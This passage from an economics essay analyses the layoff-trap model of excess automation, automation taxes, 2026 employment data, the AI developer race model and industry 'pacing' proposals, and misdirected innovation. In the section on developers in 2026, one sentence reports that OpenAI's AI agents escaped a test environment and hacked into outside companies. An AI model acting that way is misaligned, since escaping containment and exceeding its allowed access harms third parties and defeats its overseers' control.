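This weakens the claim that automation beyond the joint optimum is bad for everyone. Workers are still worse off, because lower prices make up for only part of what they lose.

### Does the lost spending come back?

In the model, most of a displaced worker's former spending is lost. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this kind of reasoning in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a response to a scenario by the firm Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cut spending, which leads to more layoffs. Albrecht does not discuss Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but they cite the same scenario as an example of public worry.

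#### Owners' spending

Albrecht first points out that, as a matter of accounting, everything the economy produces is income for somebody, so if wages fall as a share of output, owners' share rises. Owners spend some of their income and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to include owners who spend a share h of their profits in the sector. The N firms then behave as if there were only N(1 − h) + h of them. With five firms and h at 50 per cent, they behave like three firms, and each automates 58 per cent of its tasks, compared with 63 per cent when owners spend none of their profits in the sector. With h at 90 per cent, they behave like 1.4 firms, and each automates 45 per cent. The joint optimum stays at 35 per cent, so owners have to spend a very large share of their profits in the sector to remove most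 of the excess automation.

That answers the objection only within one sector. If owners spend their profits on data centres instead, the original firms still lose sales, but builders and chip makers gain them, so society as a whole doesn't lose the spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other sector. Both effects are real, but a one-sector model can't show which is larger.

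Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model this for a whole economy. Automation again shifts income from workers, who spend nearly everything, to owners, who save much of it, and no firm considers the sales that others lose when it automates. If the central bank does nothing, spending and investment fall and the economy enters a slump. If it sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before despite their smaller share of income. The bank may not always be able to do this, because full employment at first requires higher inflation, and interest rates may later reach zero, leaving the bank unable to cut them further. Fornaro and Wolf show that the loss of demand depends on policy as well as on firms, but they do not predict a slump.

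Imas describes a case that would be harder to fix in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* If owners already have about as much of everything as they want, they won't buy what workers can no longer afford, even at very low prices.

#### Falling prices and better AI

Albrecht mainly argues that prices act as a brake. When a service gets cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, which creates work. His example is the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers increased.

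The basic layoff model rules this out by holding output fixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption in another extension, where an automated task produces more than a human one. Each firm then automates even more, hoping to take customers from its rivals, but because all the firms do this, none gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. They acknowledge that they measure incomes in money, and so understate what people gain when a dollar buys more.

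Making AI easier to install can instead eliminate the excess automation, by the owners' standard. If k in the example falls from 1 to 0.35, the joint optimum rises to 0.35/0.35 = 100 per cent, which is also what firms choose when they act alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that removing integration costs entirely can lead to full automation that every owner regrets, but only if automating each task reduces sales by more than it saves in costs. In the example, it reduces sales by 0.35 and saves 0.7, so the owners would have no reason to regret full automation, although workers could still be much worse off.

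#### New work

The result depends most on how much of their lost income workers recover. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid 20 per cent more than their old ones, automation would add to the sector's sales, and ℓ would be −0.07 × (0.2/0.14) = −0.10. Competition would then lead the five firms to automate too little instead of too much, with each automating 72 per cent of its tasks when their joint optimum would be 80 per cent.

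Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because studies of past layoffs find that laid-off workers earn much less for a long time. But those studies follow the people who were laid off, whereas a firm's sales depend on what *all* workers earn, including those who get jobs that didn't exist before. The studies therefore probably overstate the loss of spending, though they are a much better guide to the harm that individual workers suffer.

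Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also model wages that fall as automation spreads. Lower wages make replacing people less profitable and so reduce automation, but they don't remove the excess automation as long as firms still want to automate at all. The entry of new firms doesn't remove it either.

### Taxing automation

As with other externalities, a tax can correct the firms' choice. Each automated task destroys ℓ in sales, and the firm that automates it bears ℓ/N of that loss, so the tax has to cover the rest, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example this is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 per automated task. The firm's net saving falls from 0.7 to 0.42, and after subtracting its own lost sales of 0.07 it automates 35 per cent of tasks, the joint optimum. Even a tax at half this rate recovers three-quarters of the lost profit, with firms automating 49 per cent of tasks.

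Some better-known policies do not change what firms do in this model. A universal basic income gives everyone the same amount, whether or not they lose their job, so it supports living standards without making layoffs less profitable. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares in their firm helps somewhat, because they spend part of the profits in the sector, but even if they received all the profits, the five firms would still automate 58 per cent.

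A voluntary agreement would also be hard to sustain, because every firm would prefer to stay out while the others joined. If four of the five firms agreed to maximise their combined profit, each would automate 42 per cent and gain 0.044 per task, while the firm that stayed out would automate 63 per cent and gain 0.081.

The tax can benefit both owners and workers, but not if all the revenue goes to retraining. Without a refund, the tax costs each firm 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098 per task, so its profit changes by 0.061 − 0.098 = −0.037, which is worse than the 0.022 it earns in the trap. The government would have to return about 0.059 of the 0.098 to leave owners no worse off, and could give the remaining 0.039 to displaced workers.

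Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can correct the problem. This is true of the six policies they compare, but their comparison leaves out the employment subsidies that Fornaro and Wolf favour. Paying a firm 0.28 for every task a person still performs lowers its saving from automation by the same amount as the tax. The subsidy would cost public money instead of raising it, but would lead firms to the same 35 per cent.

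Either policy requires the government to know ℓ, which depends on how quickly displaced workers find new income. If they end up earning more than before, the right tax becomes a subsidy for automation. The government would also have to decide what counts as an automated task, and firms might move work abroad to avoid the tax.

### What do the employment figures show?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, since technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They accept that too few workers have been displaced for such a test, and present the model as a warning about a vulnerability.

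Block, a financial technology company, cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, Sahm (2026) replied that Block is not representative of the tens of millions of businesses in the United States, and that Dorsey had other options.

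Figures for announced layoffs give some support to both. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reports that AI was the reason employers cited most often for three months in a row up to May. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reports that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November, 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. That is about a fifth of all announced cuts, but less than one in a thousand American jobs.

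The monthly figures vary widely, from about 1,300 AI-related cuts in October to 20,992 in November, so a few large announcements probably account for much of the total. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger of the same firm as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI too. Some of these plans span several years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Employers may also prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

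Announced job cuts for all reasons fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510, as Blumenfeld reports in *Challenger Report* (2026). More than half of that fall came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025, so the fall is weak evidence about AI.

The wider labour market is weak in an unusual way, with jobs and unemployment both falling. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Wages had risen by 3 per cent in a year and prices by 3.7 per cent. One economist Rainey quotes thinks the economy is close to full employment, while another sees little hiring and little firing.

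Slow hiring, rising productivity and high inflation are roughly what Fornaro and Wolf expect in the early stages of automation. But the slump they describe also involves high unemployment, which hasn't appeared, and many other things can slow hiring or raise prices. Investment in AI is also creating some jobs. Rainey attributes manufacturing's gain of 13,000 jobs in November partly to that investment, which fits Albrecht's argument about owners' spending.

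Most studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI find no clear decline in employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large a decline these studies could have missed. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. If employers turned all the saved time into lower employment, employment would fall by 0.36 on Meng and Chen's scale for each unit of time spent with AI. When they re-estimated one well-known comparison, they could not rule out a fall that large, because the data allowed a fall of up to 0.39. The same was true of a second comparison, where the expected fall was 0.35 and the data allowed up to 0.45.

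So the studies are consistent with no job losses, but also with all the time saved having become lost jobs. Even that worst case would have removed only about 2 per cent of working hours so far. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations would also miss part of the layoff trap, because a fall in consumer spending would reduce employment in both.

The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. Meng and Chen summarise an August 2026 estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of a 19 per cent employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and part of it began before generative AI. Another study found a 12.4 per cent decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In Denmark, a similar decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff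 to use AI. Young people in these occupations also lost ground during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so AI may only partly explain their current struggles.

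## Does rivalry between AI developers lead to results that none of them wants?

In the layoff trap, firms that chase profit end up earning less. Companies that race to build the most capable AI could lose much more. Testing and securing a model takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. If every company skimps on safety to keep up, none of them gains much of a lead, and everyone faces a greater risk of disaster.

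### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of this worry, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The larger µ is, the more capability affects who wins and the less a team gains by reducing safety.

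The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams have to choose without knowing how capable anyone is, themselves included. If they all choose the same s, a team that then cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so it gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

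s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, s is one-half. The winner therefore causes a disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.50 if both chose complete safety. The table shows why they don't choose it. It gives one team's expected payoff when each team can choose either complete safety or 80 per cent safety.

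| | Rival chooses 100% | Rival chooses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Team chooses 100% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Team chooses 80% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Each team does better by making the small cut, whatever its rival does, so both make it and get 0.40 instead of 0.50. Each can then gain by cutting a little more, and this continues until both reach 50 per cent.

However, a team that cut safety straight to 50 per cent while its rival stayed completely safe would get 0.44, less than the 0.50 it started with. Against such a rival, a cut benefits the team only if its safety stays above about 62 per cent. An agreement on complete safety would therefore tend to break down through small cuts, which are also the hardest to notice.

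#### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it has to limit its precautions to stay ahead. If the leader chooses safety level s and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e), where e is its hostility to the leader on a scale from 0 to 1. The leader is therefore secure only up to s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 over a fully hostile rival (e = 1), the leader takes 30 per cent of the possible precautions and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

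The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk always falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more in developing the technology. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because weak teams learn that they need to take risks and leaders learn how close behind their rivals are.

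These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, while real companies release new AI systems every few months. It also assumes that the only drawback of caution is a greater risk of losing, so it leaves out any harm to society from delaying useful technology.

### What developers said and did in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The statement's key passage, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort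 to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

Their employers largely agreed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

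Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments should seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

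The accord that followed that month was much weaker. Six AI companies signed it with President Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

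On 30 November both companies published new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a law to slow development. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the law would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, let the government block dangerous training as well as releases, and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. It would also regulate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

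#### A yardstick for the limit

Companies can agree on a limit only if they can measure how close they are to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not pass a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

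In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but objected that this loss describes a model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904. Yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as The Rupture Brief reports. If companies limited only the loss, they could keep racing to improve their models through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

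Publishing these figures also lets rivals see who is ahead. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. In the race model, moving from private to public knowledge can raise or lower the risk. It rises from 33 to 42 per cent in the last row of the table above, but falls from 56 to 42 per cent in the second. The model also leaves out agreements between companies, which would be hard to make without some such measurement.

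### Why has agreement not slowed the race?

Each company calculates its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figures and the scales aren't comparable. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays don't provide for outside checks. Anthropic has gone further, with embedded evaluators and three published measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes these measurements, which cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

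Inspection alone may not be enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The two-team example shows how large a penalty might have to be. Against a completely safe rival, the most profitable cut in precautions gains a team about 0.044. If inspectors catch one such cut in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.44 to deter it, which is nearly everything the team could expect from a race with full precautions.

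#### Competitors abroad

A limit that binds only American companies leaves others free to catch up. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear such a limit would give China the lead, as Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection of American models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

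In the race model, export controls lengthen the leader's lead, which lets it be more careful, but they may also make the rivals more hostile, which would reduce safety. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while hostility rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. Amodei also wants cooperation with China and welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

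#### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to slow down gives their customers less than competition would. On 18 September, six days after reports of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on roughly these grounds. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

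Amodei had already described some useful kinds of coordination as "legally challenging", and he asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could also use an exemption for safety talks to discuss prices or release dates.

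Antitrust law helps explain why the companies have no joint limit, but not how fast each has chosen to go. A company can slow down without an agreement with its rivals. It can also support a law that imposes the same limit on everyone, as Amodei now does.

Such a law faces its own obstacles. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would have let the federal government block models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside his own company. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one of the professors Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Another thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

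### Who would gain from a slower race?

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. Karpf, who wants stricter regulation than Sacks does, is also suspicious. He pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public.

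Some parts of the plan would favour the leader, but others would not. Embedded evaluators and mandatory tests cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they would protect the companies already ahead. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader first and give followers time to catch up. A limit on the whole industry's rate of progress could keep companies in their current order.

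A rule that serves a developer's own interests may still improve safety. In the race model, a leader whose lead doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 can double its precautions, so a rule that entrenched the leader could reduce the risk of disaster even if it were also regulatory capture. In exchange for that safety, the public would face higher prices and more concentrated power. Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

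Speed also has benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the present risk of losing all the value of successful AI is 10 per cent, a delay that sacrifices 1 per cent of that value is worthwhile when it lowers the risk below about 9.1 per cent. People who think the risk is tiny, or that extra time would hardly reduce it, can therefore oppose a slowdown without being reckless. For them, a fast race is good for society even though some developers dislike it, just as a price war between two shops is good for customers.

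### What have companies given up?

In 2026, several companies accepted a worse or later product for the sake of safety, so competition does not make restraint impossible.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

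This is useful evidence because Moonshot is neither American nor the overall leader, and Chinese competitors are the usual reason given for not slowing down. But the sacrifice was small. In early December the model led all open-weight models on an index that Sebastian Raschka cites in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so Moonshot evidently kept its position despite the cut. Even after the cut, the model was far better at hacking than the previous version. A company also gives up less by removing one dangerous skill than by delaying all the others.

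*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both companies had their own reasons for caution, since a stolen or uncontrollable model would also hurt its developer.

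Amodei also argues that safety can give a company an edge, in what he calls a Race to the Top. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the race model, precautions would then raise a team's capability, which could remove the reason to cut them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Candidates are also more likely to choose a company for practices they can see than for slow, private work on security.

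### Which kind of problem is it?

Calls for a joint slowdown are consistent with both a social dilemma and a coordination failure. In a social dilemma, each company would keep racing even if it were sure its rivals would slow down, whereas in a coordination failure that assurance would lead it to slow down too. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races as both. Dasdan argues that AI development is a social dilemma if the payoffs satisfy certain inequalities, but whether they do is an empirical question.

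The two-team example suggests that the answer depends partly on inspection. If teams can make small cuts to safety unnoticed, they are in a social dilemma. Suppose instead that inspectors reliably prevent every cut except an open one to 50 per cent. A team then gets 0.50 if both stay completely safe and 0.44 if only it makes the cut. If its rival has made the cut, the team gets 0.25 by following and 0.13 by staying safe. Each team now does best by matching its rival, so the race has become a coordination failure, and a credible promise could be enough to keep it safe. Better measurement could therefore be valuable even without large penalties.

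At present the pace of development looks more like a social dilemma. Rival leaders publicly endorsed a slowdown but didn't arrange one, though they may simply have doubted each other. Amodei now wants a binding law because, Stanton reports, he thinks one company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however safely the others operate. But the temptation to race can't be overwhelming, since Anthropic and OpenAI each held back alone for a time. They may also care about more than profit, which their unusual corporate structures allow. Repeated releases should make cooperation easier by giving companies chances to respond if another breaks an agreement, but that helps little if they expect one breakthrough to decide the race.

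A third possibility is that some leaders prefer a fast race even to a slowdown that everyone joins. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei wants "to keep going full speed ahead" and that Musk would never slow down. If so, the developers are getting what they want, and the problem is the risk they impose on everyone else. Liability or regulation might solve that problem, but coordination between the developers wouldn't.

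How companies respond when a rival stops would help to distinguish these cases. If competitors knew about OpenAI's pause in September and sped up to exploit it, that would be evidence against a coordination failure. A more direct test would be for one company to offer a binding contract to slow down if named rivals did the same, with evaluators inside each company and penalties for cheating. Rivals should want to sign if they are caught in a social dilemma, but would find reasons not to if they prefer the race.

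## Do commercial incentives steer AI away from problems with large social benefits?

A slower race would give AI developers more time for safety, but it wouldn't change which problems they work on. The critics' third premise is that firms pass up large opportunities, which they may do when others would get nearly all of the benefit.

### Why the better project can lose money

Suppose an AI company can adapt its models either to write advertisements or to help public clinics catch a disease early.

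| | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share the maker collects | 30% | 0.5% |
| Maker's revenue | 30 | 5 |
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Maker's gain | 20 | −5 |
| Society's net gain | 90 | 990 |

Project Y adds eleven times as much net value as Project X, but the company chooses X because it can collect a much larger share of X's value (its appropriability).

Commercial incentives rank projects wrongly because the share of social value that innovators capture differs between projects. If every innovator captured 2.2 per cent, Nordhaus's average for the United States, firms would start too few projects, but among projects with the same cost, the most valuable would still earn the most. Economists therefore distinguish the direction of innovation from its amount.

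Subsidising all research is the usual remedy for too little innovation, but it does little to change which projects companies choose. Suppose projects X and Y each cost 10, and X would bring in 30 while Y would bring in 5. If the government paid half the cost of both, X would make a profit of 25 and Y would break even. If it paid the whole cost, X would make 30 and Y would make 5. A company with enough engineers for only one project would choose X in either case. A grant for Y alone would have to exceed 5 to make Y profitable, and 25 to make it more profitable than X.

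### How large is the distortion?

*Distorted Innovation*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), tries to measure how far markets steer innovation away from its best direction. Acemoglu accepts, much as Hayek did, that competing firms are better than governments at experimenting. But he lists five forces that can push all firms the same way: harms that nobody pays for, higher mark-ups in some fields, scientific fashion, effects on inequality that no firm takes into account, and failure to coordinate on a better approach. He estimates only the first two, because a government could correct those without guessing which inventions will succeed.

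| Field | What the market overproduces | Best ratio to the alternative, as a share of the market's ratio | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Automation | 82% | About 1% |
| Health care | Cures, relative to prevention | 43–45% | 5–6% of health consumption |
| Energy | Fossil-fuel technology | 44–57% | 2–3% |

The estimate for manufacturing starts from a small externality. Workers who lose their jobs typically earn about 15 per cent less afterwards, which suggests that their old wage was higher than the value of what they could do elsewhere. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage, and so automates some work that would be cheaper for society to leave to people. Acemoglu puts the resulting externality, τ, at 0.07. His estimates fit the formula

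best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

where σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ measures how much past advances in a field help with the next ones. For automation σ is 1.69 and δσ is about 0.4, so the result is 0.93 to the power of 2.8, or 0.82. With δ at zero, it would have been 0.88. Past work on automation makes more of it worthwhile, and this increases the distortion from about 12 to 18 per cent.

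Acemoglu has some evidence that the next dollar would do more good in prevention, which Rosenstein says is neglected. In a sample of 71 new medical technologies, the preventive ones produced about 60 per cent more healthy life per dollar. However, companies that sell cures charge about 170 per cent more than it costs to make another unit, while companies in prevention charge 46 per cent more. The table's health estimate is based on this difference in mark-ups. When Acemoglu used the difference in healthy life instead, the estimated loss was 17 to 18 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

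He asks readers to treat all these figures with "ample caution", and none of them concerns modern AI. The automation estimate uses patents from 1986 to 2015, and the estimated loss falls to 0.2 per cent if only half of workers earn more than they could elsewhere. The estimate supports the claim that markets lean too far towards automation, but a loss of 1 per cent or less is too small to show that a society is locked into a much worse outcome.

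### Replacing people or helping them

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that displace workers without raising productivity much. In an article for MIT Sloan, Brown gives self-checkout kiosks and automated customer service as examples. Suppose a cashier costs a shop 10 an hour, a kiosk does the same work for 9.50, and the cashier's next job would produce 8.50. The shop saves 0.50, but society loses 1 because it spends 9.50 on the kiosk to free labour worth 8.50. If the kiosk cost 3, society would gain 5.50, so the problem arises only when automation saves the firm little. Unlike the loss in the layoff trap, this one doesn't depend on the cashier spending less.

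In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers, managers and governments all have too much reason to favour AI that imitates people over AI that extends what people can do. Human abilities are convenient targets for researchers because they are obviously possible. For managers, labour is usually the largest cost, and replacing one task at a time is easy to test. The US tax code adds to the bias by taxing labour more heavily than equipment.

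In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the mythical inventor, had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but machines would have treated the sick with bloodletting, just as their doctors did. Most of the gains in living standards since then have come from goods that didn't exist at the time.

Brynjolfsson's other example is bookshops. Jeff Bezos could have cut costs a little by replacing the cashiers with robots, but Amazon reinvented the shop. In terms of local optima, robot cashiers are the small change that a step-by-step search would find, and Amazon is the distant but much better design. The example illustrates the kind of opportunity that cautious firms miss, but also how a newcomer seeking profit can find it without help from policy.

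In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the argument to current AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. As an example, they compare two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, while the other helps a trained mechanic diagnose harder faults and learn from them. Both could keep planes flying, but the first makes the mechanic's training less valuable.

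They give two reasons why firms might choose the first tool even when the second is more productive. The first is that automation can raise the owners' income even when it lowers output. Suppose a firm produces 100, of which skilled workers get 50 because they are hard to replace. If automation reduces output to 95, after the cost of the machines, but cuts the workers' share to 35, the owners' share rises from 50 to 60. The second reason is that developers have built their businesses around selling automation and, in the economists' view, regard machines that surpass all human abilities as their field's highest goal.

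The evidence that this is happening is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how investment divides between the two kinds of tool, and rely on anecdotes. Some of their own examples are commercial, such as an assistant Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers, which reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports. The economists also doubted that AI could soon be trusted to work alone. AI agents now often finish long software tasks without help, so the technical case for collaboration is weaker than it was in February, at least for computer work.

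The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects to the category of "pro-worker AI". Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill can lower the pay of those who already had it. By that standard, he points out, teaching everyone to read was not clearly pro-worker either. He wants advocates to identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels.

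This is a fair demand, and *Distorted Innovation* partly meets it. The gap between a worker's wage and what the worker could produce elsewhere is a specific cost that firms ignore, and a government could correct for it without deciding which tools are pro-worker. But on Acemoglu's figures, the gap would justify only a modest correction.

### Cancer trials and the patent clock

The most careful evidence that profit steers research away from valuable problems comes from medicine. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) matches data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates.

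A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer. Showing this takes much longer when the patients would have lived for many years anyway. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, the one in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, and the one in patients whose cancer had not spread took 18 years. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, which companies usually file when they discover a drug, not when they start selling it. If each trial had begun on the day of the application, the first drug would have had 17 years of protected sales and the second only 2. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a public body, paid for the long one.

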